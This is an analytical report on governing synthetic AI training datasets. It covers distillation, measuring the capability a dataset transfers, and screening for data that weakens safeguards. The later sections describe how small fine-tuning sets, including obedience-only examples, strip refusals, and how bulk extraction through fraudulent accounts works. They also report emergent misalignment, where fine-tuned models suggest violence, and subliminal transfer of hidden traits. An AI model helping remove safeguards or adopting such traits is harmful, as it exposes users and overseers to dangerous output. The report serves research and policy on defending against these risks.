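# Governing synthetic training datasets as dual-use artifacts

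## What synthetic training datasets are and why they can be misused

A synthetic training dataset is a collection of examples, written wholly or mostly by an AI model, that developers use to train another AI model. The examples may be questions with answers, worked solutions to mathematics problems, code, or logs of a model operating software. Researchers call the model that writes the examples the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation.

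Some writers use "synthetic data" more broadly. Mantellassi (2024), in *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, includes any generated data that imitates the statistical properties of real records, as well as datasets that mix generated and real records. That definition covers simulated images for training military target-recognition systems, which raise questions of accuracy and bias. Text from a language model raises the same questions, but training on that text can also give one company's model some of the abilities of another's, or teach a model to answer requests it should refuse.

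Developers turned to model-written data partly because human text is running short. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a projection that developers will use up the public stock of human-written text around 2028. Generated text is also cheaper than paid annotation, and developers can set its style, difficulty and range of topics.

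What people can do with such data depends on their access to models. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Some companies keep the weights private and let customers query the model through an app or an API, an interface that takes a prompt from the customer's software and returns an answer. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a law paper, classifies these as closed-weight models. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

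The difference between API access and a downloadable model matters most for safeguards, which are the refusals that developers train into a model and the filters and monitoring they place around it. An API provider can watch requests, tighten filters and close accounts. Someone who has downloaded a model can leave out the filters and weaken or remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

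### How a dataset is made

Making a synthetic dataset usually starts with seed prompts, a small set of examples written by people. The dataset author gives the teacher model some of these, asks for more of the same kind, and then collects the teacher's answers. Other authors give the teacher existing questions instead.

Raw output contains repeats, nonsense and errors, so the dataset's creator then filters it. Van Duijn and colleagues list the usual operations: removing near-duplicates, discarding text that a reference model rates as incoherent, checking the format, and having another model score what remains. Code and mathematics allow a stricter test, since a program can run the code or check the result. The creator may then keep the dataset for private use, sell it, or upload it with a licence and a description.

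Finally a trainer fine-tunes a student. A trainer with full access to the teacher could make the student match the teacher's whole probability distribution q over the next token (a word or a piece of one). At each position in the text, training would shrink a measure of the distance between q and the student's own distribution p. A dataset of text records only the token that the teacher actually produced. In that case q collapses to a probability of 1 on that token, and the quantity to minimise becomes

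L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's text and θ stands for the student's parameters. This is the ordinary loss function of supervised fine-tuning: the student learns to give a higher probability to the words the teacher wrote.

Someone who trains a student model on a public file of a teacher model's answers doesn't get the teacher's relative confidence in the alternatives, but needs no API account, no dealings with the provider, and no knowledge of which model wrote the text. The provider therefore can't monitor these users or cut them off. The student can also generate another dataset, which can pass on its errors and habits along with its skills.

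### Stanford Alpaca

The best-known early example dates from 13 March 2023, when Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, announced a small instruction-following model they built at Stanford. They began with 175 human-written instruction-answer pairs. In each request to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, they included three of these pairs as examples and requested a batch of 20 tasks. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, reprints the prompt, which specifies varied verbs, instructions of one or two sentences and answers under 100 words.

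The team collected 52,000 examples for less than $500, about a cent each. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model for three hours on eight graphics processors, spending under $100. In a blind comparison on everyday tasks such as writing emails, five of the student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the teacher model's 89 times. The team acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity. It is decent evidence that Alpaca could write short answers people liked as much as the teacher's, but weak evidence that the two models were equally capable.

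Taori and colleagues published the data and the recipe for academic research and ruled out commercial use for three reasons: Meta had licensed LLaMA for non-commercial purposes only, OpenAI's terms prohibited developing models that compete with its own, and the team had not designed adequate safety measures. They released the data file under the Creative Commons *Attribution-NonCommercial 4.0 International* licence, which lets people copy and adapt a work for non-commercial purposes if they credit it. Its 52,000 short answers are a very small dataset by the standards of 2026, when teams of cooperating models write entire training corpora and providers accuse rivals of extracting answers in bulk.

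### Kinds of data and the people who handle them

Alpaca's examples are instruction-answer pairs, the simplest kind. A reasoning trace adds the steps a model writes before its final answer, so the student model trains on a method as well as a result. Preference data contains several ranked answers to the same question. For Zephyr, a small chat model, strong teacher models both wrote and ranked the answers, which avoided most of the cost of human judges.

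Agent transcripts record a sequence of actions. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate them with a question about the weekend weather in Leiden. One model generates the user's request and a forecasting tool, another calls the tool, receives a simulated forecast and recommends taking an umbrella on Saturday, and a checker keeps the transcript only if the call matches the request and the answer matches the forecast. Finally, safety data consists of dangerous or provocative requests together with refusals, harmful answers or labels. Developers use it to train and test refusals and filters.

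The provider is the company that offers access to the teacher. The dataset author prompts the teacher, filters the output and decides what to publish. A hosting platform, such as GitHub or Hugging Face, stores the file and serves the downloads. The trainer fine-tunes a student on the file. One party can hold several of these roles. With Alpaca, OpenAI was the provider, GitHub was the host, and the Stanford team was both the dataset author and the first trainer. Anyone who downloaded the file could also train a student on it.

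### BeaverTails, a dataset with two uses

A technology is called dual-use when it serves a legitimate purpose but also lends itself to harm, as some pathogen research does. BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University, closely fits this description. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built it to teach models to tell dangerous answers from safe ones. They took questions that people had written to provoke chatbots and put each one to Alpaca-7B several times, with the randomness turned up so that the answers would differ. A team of more than 70 crowdworkers then judged the question-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm, including self-harm, terrorism and financial crime, and marked each pair safe or unsafe. The larger of the two releases contains 333,963 judgements on 99,734 distinct pairs, and about 55% of them are labelled unsafe.

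Ji and colleagues used the smaller release to train a model that screens answers. They also used it to train separate scoring models for helpfulness and harmlessness, with which they fine-tuned Alpaca-7B towards safer behaviour. They acknowledged that the same data could train a harmful assistant. The safe/unsafe labels that make the dataset useful for defence also make this easy, because a trainer can keep only the unsafe pairs and fine-tune a model on them to comply with harmful requests.

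Researchers who build defences routinely select the unsafe samples from a dataset, because they need an attack to test against. *Representation Noising* (2024) kept the unsafe questions paired with unsafe answers, generated a matching refusal for each, and used the resulting 18,106 samples both to protect a model and to attack it. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) used only the unsafe samples from the smaller BeaverTails release for harmful fine-tuning.

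BeaverTails would probably teach a modern model little that it does not already know, because its answers came from a weak model and average about 61 words in the smaller release. The main danger is that it could teach a model to comply with harmful requests. Training on it is therefore much more worrying for a model that has dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it than it was for Alpaca.

### How a dataset differs from model weights

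Debates about open-weight models are the nearest precedent for governing datasets, and some of their lessons apply. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that developers cannot recall weights after release. Released data files cannot be recalled either. The Stanford team took down Alpaca's public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, but could not have withdrawn the copies of its data. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) still used 20,000 of the Alpaca examples for training nearly three years later.

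A dataset differs from a model in other respects, starting with its size. Willison lists the Alpaca data at 21.7 megabytes and the full-sized 7-billion-parameter model at 13.48 gigabytes, more than 600 times as large. A file as small as the Alpaca data fits in an email attachment, and monitoring for very large uploads will not detect it.

People can also read the dataset. Willison loaded all 52,000 examples into a database in a web browser and searched them for particular words, which nobody can do with a model's seven billion weights. Reviewing the data this way gets harder as datasets grow. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that synthetic corpora are typically too large for anyone to audit exhaustively, and that an attacker could hide a few malicious examples in one.

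Trainers can split a dataset and mix it with others, as the 2026 researchers did when they combined Alpaca data with BeaverTails and with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Weights keep the abilities of the model they came from, apart from what later fine-tuning changes, but the same dataset can train any student model, including one that did not exist when the dataset was published. An author who tests a dataset on the open-weight models of its release year is therefore testing it on weaker students than it will eventually be used to train.

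Many parties can use the same copy of the data at once, a property economists call non-rivalry. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) describes this property and notes that a market in data can form only if sellers can exclude people who have not paid. Anyone who wants to keep a dataset from dangerous users faces the same problem.

A dataset does nothing by itself. Using it to train a model takes a base model, computing power and someone who knows how to fine-tune, so in principle somebody could intervene between download and harm. The time to do so can be short, since Alpaca's fine-tuning took three hours and cost $100. A dataset that spells out a dangerous procedure is an exception, because people can follow the instructions without training a model.

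### The controls in dispute

Mantellassi reports no expert consensus on whether synthetic datasets need their own rules and places them in a regulatory grey zone, noting that the European Union's AI Act and its data protection regulation mention synthetic data only in passing, if at all. Thakur and Hausenloy's *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data* (2025) argues that synthetic data can help malicious actors and may undermine policies that govern AI through computing power or data. Hyperdimensional's *Synthetic Data in AI* (2024), a newsletter essay, argues instead that the law should punish what users do, because the techniques change too fast for rules on models to keep up and data that a company generates for its own training is a form of speech. That argument is persuasive for ordinary instruction data but weaker where the possible harm is so severe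 that punishment afterwards would come too late.

The disagreement centres on three controls. The first is release norms, the shared expectations about what an author publishes, to whom, and after which checks. Taori and colleagues reasoned that the recipe was the risky part of their release, and that because it was so simple, the data added "minimal further risk". This argument is about marginal gain, or what a dataset adds beyond the best freely available substitute. It was sound for a file that anyone could recreate for $500, but it does not hold for a dataset that took months of expert work, or whose teacher model no longer answers the questions used to create it.

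Provenance tracking means recording which models, people and sources produced a dataset, and under which terms. The record for BeaverTails is complicated because its answers came from Alpaca-7B, which was itself trained on an OpenAI model's outputs. Details can also get lost when data is reused. The 2026 study that reused both datasets lists 27,186 safe pairs from the smaller BeaverTails release, but Ji and colleagues had labelled only 43% of its 30,207 pairs safe, or about 12,900. The two counts cannot rest on the same labels, and anyone building on the study needs to know which examples were used in training.

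A provider's terms of service, the conditions for using its model, often include an output restriction, which forbids training other models on the answers. OpenAI had such a restriction when the Stanford team generated its data, and the team cited it as a reason to forbid commercial use, so it had some effect on people who intended to comply. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* casts doubt on whether these restrictions could be enforced against people who do not intend to. A trainer who downloads the finished file may never have accepted the provider's terms.

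## Measuring how much capability a dataset passes on

The Stanford team published Alpaca's data, arguing that it added almost nothing to what anyone could already do. Anyone who wants to make the same argument about a new dataset has to train models and compare them, because a dataset's size and its teacher model's reputation are poor guides to what a student model will learn from it.

### The test and an invented example

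The tester chooses a student model and a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmark has to test the ability of concern, since a high score in general knowledge is weak evidence of skill at breaking into computers. The tester first scores the student before any fine-tuning. Next, the tester fine-tunes a fresh copy of the student on the best freely available substitute for the dataset under review, such as a public dataset or answers collected from an open-weight teacher, and scores that copy. Finally, the tester fine-tunes another fresh copy on the dataset itself, with the same computing power and equal care over the training settings, and compares the three scores.

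Suppose the student scores 40 without the dataset, 52 after training on the substitute and 58 after training on the dataset. Then

raw gain = 58 − 40 = 18

marginal gain = 58 − 52 = 6

Decisions about release should depend on the marginal gain, because it measures the difference the decision can make. If the author withholds the file, a malicious trainer will use the substitute and reach 52, so withholding lowers that person's result by 6 points, not 18. Honest users lose the same 6 points. A small marginal gain therefore weakens the case for restrictions but also reduces the loss they impose on honest users.

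Trainers can mix datasets, so a careful tester also trains a copy of the model on the substitute and the dataset together. If that copy scores 63, the dataset adds 11 points to what people could already do with the substitute alone. That gain is the better figure to use.

The marginal gain is also harder to measure than the raw gain. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the difference between two students that each solve about half of them has a standard error of roughly 3 points from chance alone. A gain of 18 points is about six standard errors from zero, while a gain of 6 is only about two. With 100 tasks, the standard error grows to about 7 points, which is larger than the marginal gain itself. Comparing the students task by task reduces the uncertainty, and repeating each training run several times shows how much the scores vary by chance.

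### What students have learned from reasoning traces

Two projects from early 2025 produced large gains with reasoning traces. For s1, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 questions and collected a reasoning trace and an answer to each from a Google Gemini model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on these examples. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, before this training and 15 after it. It solved 17 when the team also made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, so the dataset accounts for seven of the nine extra problems.

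The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the same examination. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and that version scored 47.0%. The 25.6-point difference approximates the dataset's marginal gain, because a developer with no teacher model to copy would usually use reinforcement learning.

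In both projects the students saw the teacher's full reasoning. Many providers now hide that text and show customers a summary, and Anthropic has tested how much the full text matters. The results accompanied its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October. The students learned from the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8 and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for which a model must write a fix that passes the project's tests. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives scores of 80.4% for students trained on full reasoning traces and 71.8% for those trained on summarised traces.

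The gap of 8.6 points equals 43 of the 500 tasks. It is about three standard errors wide, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of tasks. The teacher scored 88.6%, a figure that Faros' *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8* takes from Anthropic's documentation. Students with full traces therefore scored 8.2 points below the teacher, and students with summaries 16.8 points below.

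By the test above, the marginal gain of full traces is 8.6 points when summaries are the substitute. The raw gain from either dataset depends on the students' score before training, so the whole result would mean something different for a student that began at 70% than for one that began at 30%.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to show that hiding traces works, but its rival OpenAI obtained a result in the same direction. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, compared student models that received exact traces with students that received high-level summaries. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), the students that received exact traces did better on coding and defensive security work, both after supervised fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning.

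Summaries can still pass on a great deal of capability. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students on a teacher's agent transcripts from long tasks and left the space for reasoning empty. To keep each student close to its original behaviour, they penalised it for departing from its earlier outputs. When allowed to reason again at test time, the students reasoned in their own style and acted like the teacher. The researchers then added short summaries of the teacher's reasoning after the empty space.

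One of their students was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in simulated apps, its score rose from 7% to 18% after training on the actions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight teacher. Adding the summaries raised it to 35%. The student reached 48% when the teacher was GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, and the training data included only Luna's visible outputs and the reasoning summaries that OpenAI's API returns. Training on Luna's data also raised the student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 3% to 28%.

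The AppWorld scores are nearly a real version of the invented example. The raw gain from the closed teacher is 41 points. An open-weight teacher, which anyone can use without a provider's permission, brings the student to 35%, so the marginal gain is about 13 points. That figure is rough because the two sets of summaries also differ, but it is less than a third of the raw gain.

### Why reading the data is not enough

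Some researchers express a student's improvement as a share of the distance to a stronger model:

share of the gap closed = (score with the dataset − score without it) ÷ (stronger model's score − score without it)

If the stronger model in the invented example scores 70, the dataset closes 18 ÷ 30, or 60%, of the gap. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) used a similar measure in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*. They found that fine-tuning on harmless-looking outputs from a safeguarded model closed about 40% of the gap between an open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model in a hazardous field.

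Finding no dangerous instructions in a dataset therefore doesn't show whether a student model trained on it will become better at dangerous tasks. Reading the examples still catches procedures that people could follow directly, but it can't replace the training test, because a reviewer judges examples one at a time while a student learns from all of them together. A provider's output filters have the same weakness when they judge each answer separately.

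If a dataset's author has reason to suspect a serious hazard, someone has to train a student model on the data and measure its performance on the hazardous task itself. Few dataset authors can do this. The fine-tuning may be cheap, as it was for Alpaca, but judging the answers takes specialists, and the test produces a model that nobody should release. That effort would be out of proportion to the risk for writing exercises or ordinary mathematics problems. Checking whether the data weakens a student's refusals requires a separate test.

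### The dispute over how much Chinese developers gain

Estimates of how much distillation contributes in practice vary much more than the laboratory results. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argued that these developers' rapid progress has misled observers, and that their advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models".

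Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, which develops open models, doubted this within days in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, enough to improve a model's fine-tuning meaningfully. The fine-tuning dataset for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 model had 20 billion tokens. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

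Lambert also doubted how much developers can do with the tokens. Researchers have seen many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made a student worse, so using them well is a research problem. Reinforcement learning, now a large part of training the best models, needs answers that the student generates itself, not another model's, and generating them takes most of the computing. Lambert granted that distillation can produce very large improvements in a particular skill for a developer who lacks a full training process for it, and that Claude was an especially valuable teacher of agentic behaviour at the time. But Lambert concluded that distillation is not a crucial factor in the Chinese developers' abilities.

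*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reaches the opposite conclusion from some of the same figures. It compares Lambert's estimate with the data used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens, and concludes that the extracted volume is orders of magnitude larger, even when divided among the three companies. An equal division gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is about 8 to 21 times the DeepSeek-R1 figure, or roughly one order of magnitude. The companies' shares were also far from equal, as the table shows by applying Lambert's assumption to each company's exchanges.

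| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens | Multiple of DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 |

These volumes cover only what Anthropic detected on its own services, and CNAS thinks the total is likely far larger. Token counts are also a weak measure of benefit. Judging by the DeepSeek row, distillation from Claude would seem to have hardly mattered to that company, and it is unclear from the MiniMax row whether 200 billion tokens raised a score by two points or twenty.

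CNAS also argues from the firms' behaviour. They are skilled and compete in a fierce market, so if distillation did not benefit them, "it would be a remarkable strategic error". This is good evidence that the firms expected a benefit but poor evidence of its size, because buying answers can be worthwhile just to save money. Lambert describes API access as a way to get more computing power without owning the chips, which matters to companies under export controls.

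No independent measurement shows conclusively how much capability Chinese models gained from extracted data. Epoch AI has tested some public distilled models and found meaningful improvements on specific benchmarks, but these tests were limited. As CNAS explains, a direct measurement would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the extracted data. Outside analysts don't have the starting model, its proprietary training data, or the extracted answers, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Analysts can't infer the answer from finished models either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software benchmarks than on abstract puzzles, but one would expect this whether their developers had copied software skills from Claude or had put their own limited resources into software because it earns money.

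The October experiment supports Anthropic on one point, because it is strong evidence that full traces are valuable. But Lambert's doubts are about how much worse the Chinese models would be if their developers had used the next best source. Nobody has measured that, and Anthropic's claim of significant dependence goes further than the public evidence. The provider's commercial complaint does not depend on the answer, because a rival that copies answers instead of doing a year of work has taken something of value, even if it would eventually have reached the same score alone.

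### How the test can mislead

Leaked answers can inflate the measured gain in capability. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects whose fixes are also public, so a teacher model may have seen the fixes in training, and copies may end up in the dataset. A student model that memorises them scores higher without improving at programming. Answers also leak during testing. In the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports finding 11 unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

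A correction of that size would hardly change a raw gain of 18 points, but a marginal gain of one or two points could come entirely from leaked answers. Testers can search the dataset for benchmark text and test on unpublished tasks, or on tasks written after the teacher's training ended.

Testing with a weak student model usually makes a dataset look less potent than it is. Kopiczko and colleagues trained students of two sizes on the actions of the same open-weight teacher on AppWorld. The 4-billion-parameter student gained 11 points, and the 32-billion-parameter student gained 13, reaching 25%. A weak student can also make a dataset look more potent, if it learns a skill from the data that a strong student already has. Testers should therefore include the strongest open-weight student they can afford to train.

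A student model's abilities also depend partly on how many outputs the trainer obtains and how much computing power is available, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. A trial on a tenth of a dataset can miss most of its effect. Training methods also improve after a dataset is released, so a file of actions without reasoning is more useful to a trainer who knows the *CoT-Proxy* method than it was a year earlier.

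An estimate of marginal gain needs a date and a named substitute, because the gain changes as substitutes improve, sometimes within weeks. The s1 team soon replaced its Gemini traces with DeepSeek-R1's traces for the same questions and got a better model, so the original traces quickly lost much of their value. If the concern is misuse, finished open-weight models are also substitutes. In August, Ornith (2026), a developer of open models, announced a 35-billion-parameter model that scored 79.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 76.0% for Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B and 52.0% for Google's Gemma 4-31B. By October, when Anthropic published its result of 80.4% for distilled students, anyone could download a model that scored only 1.4 points lower. Measured against Gemma, the students' advantage would have been 28.4 points.

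When the standard is applied repeatedly, small gains can add up, because each published dataset becomes the substitute that the next one is measured against. Five authors in turn could each show a marginal gain of 6 points and conclude that release was harmless, but together raise freely available capability by 30 points. Hosting platforms and policy staff can detect this cumulative gain by also measuring each new dataset against a fixed starting point, such as the best substitute available a year earlier.

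## Screening for data that weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning on a dataset can make a model more dangerous without adding to its abilities, because the model may start answering harmful requests it used to refuse. Some people build datasets for this purpose, and ordinary instruction data can have a milder version of the effect by accident. Other data gives a student model traits that no reader would find in the text, such as a liking for one politician or a general tendency to give harmful advice. Reading the examples catches much of the deliberate material but little of the rest, so a reviewer also has to train a model on the data and test it.

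### Datasets built to remove refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how little harmful data it takes to undo a model's safety training. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on small sets of harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They then gave each model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade.

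"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses to harmful test prompts from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. With 100 examples, the rates reached 91.8% and 80.0%. The ten-example run on OpenAI's fine-tuning service cost less than $0.20, and the service's moderation of training data flagged nothing.

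Another set of ten examples contained no harmful text but trained the models to treat obedience as their main purpose. It raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 87.3%, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of the examples. The chat models tested are long out of date, but the experiment still shows that a small file can be as effective as a large one, so reviewers can't assume that such data is safe below a certain size.

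Two later studies counted what people have put on Hugging Face. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, trained a classifier on the descriptions of known models and datasets and the links between them, then used it to label the rest. They identified 559 datasets, of which 161 had refusals and similar content stripped out and 398 contained harmful material. AI models wrote at least 55 of the harmful ones. The researchers also gave 55 harmful prompts to a sample of models fine-tuned on such data and to the models they came from. The original models answered 20.6% of the prompts, and the fine-tuned ones answered 77.6%. A response counted as an answer if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases. This test misses refusals worded differently, so both figures are probably somewhat high.

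10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026. It lists 12,360 entries connected with removing safeguards: 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and only 178 datasets.

Neither study gives a reliable total. Some of Lin and colleagues' 11,598 models, including the most downloaded, never had safeguards to remove, and 10a Labs relied on a single AI classifier without checking its labels against human judgement. The dataset counts differ partly because Lin and colleagues started from the training data that model authors had listed, while 10a Labs searched by keyword. Both found far more finished models than datasets, so most people who want a model without refusals can download one without handling the training data.

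### Ordinary data that erodes refusals

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 on Alpaca's instruction data, which was not designed to cause harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. A human-written instruction set produced slightly smaller rises.

The effect persists in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data. Most of their 138 runs used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on to them. They measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and counted a run as weakening refusals if compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in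 84 runs. The table gives the results for seven of the models, each trained three times with LoRA on 1,600 examples from each dataset.

| Training data | Runs that weakened refusals | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Human-written general instructions | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Coding instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| School mathematics problems | 3 of 21 | little change |
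| Medical questions | 0 of 21 | little change |

A plausible reason for the split is that instruction data consists of varied requests that the assistant always fulfils, while a mathematics set trains one narrow kind of answer. But mathematics data is not reliably safe. The three mathematics runs that weakened refusals all involved one model, whose harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, whereas Cao and colleagues found almost no loss in that model. Different training settings or scoring methods could explain the conflict.

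Small changes in procedure can change the result. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety scores varied surprisingly after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, runs that differed only in their random seed had compliance rates a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26. Longer training can also reverse the loss of safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small models on tasks with checkable answers. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and fell later. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started.

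Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to every fine-tuned version. At the last word of the request, the probe still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last position before the answer begins, harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side. The median separation there was 38% of its original size where refusals had weakened, compared with 87% where they had survived.

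So the models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but it led to a refusal less often. This fits with how few examples it takes to remove refusals, since training can break that link without erasing any knowledge. It also suggests that adding refusals to the training data should help, and Qi and colleagues found that it does. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%. Doubling the safety examples brought no further improvement.

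### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several open-weight models on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The second result matters for screening because the same flawed code can have different effects depending on the conversation around it.

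The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the best-known figure, 20%, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 5,400 training examples and 600 held back for checking. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it in both of two runs, both very large, with 235 and 671 billion parameters. Three more showed it in one run. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared, so stopping training early can often avoid it.

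The size threshold seems to be specific to insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice and never after training on insecure code. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with sound answers, and these stayed close to normal. This is good evidence that the flawed answers, rather than fine-tuning in general, cause the change, although the team trained each model only once per dataset.

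*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow training data did produce misalignment, but that the results were highly sensitive to minor surface features of the examples. It argues that earlier demonstrations may overstate how robust the effect is. A reviewer should therefore treat emergent misalignment as a real possibility for data full of bad advice or concealed flaws, but as unlikely in any particular training run on a small model.

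### Subliminal learning

A security expert can see the flaws in insecure code, but a trait can also pass through data that has no visible connection to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and asked it for something unrelated, such as the next numbers in a sequence. After removing every answer that was badly formatted or referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named the teacher's favourite animal much more often than a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. The same method transmitted misalignment, and it worked with code and reasoning traces as well as numbers.

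The effect generally required teacher and student to start from the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + εd the teacher's parameters after a small change in the direction d. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the starting model's by about εJd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A student that starts at θ₀ and learns to copy the teacher's output, with squared error as the loss, moves in the direction Jᵀ(εJd). The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

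d · Jᵀ(εJd) = ε‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves towards the teacher's change or at right angles to it, never away from it, even when the inputs are number sequences. A student with a different starting point has a different matrix of derivatives, so it can also move away from the teacher's change. The calculation assumes small changes and access to the teacher's full output, so it makes the effect plausible but not guaranteed for a student trained only on text.

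Replications have confirmed the effect and found that it varies by model and type of data. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, used 10,000 filtered examples per teacher. With Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student, the student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Chess moves transmitted traits less strongly than numbers did.

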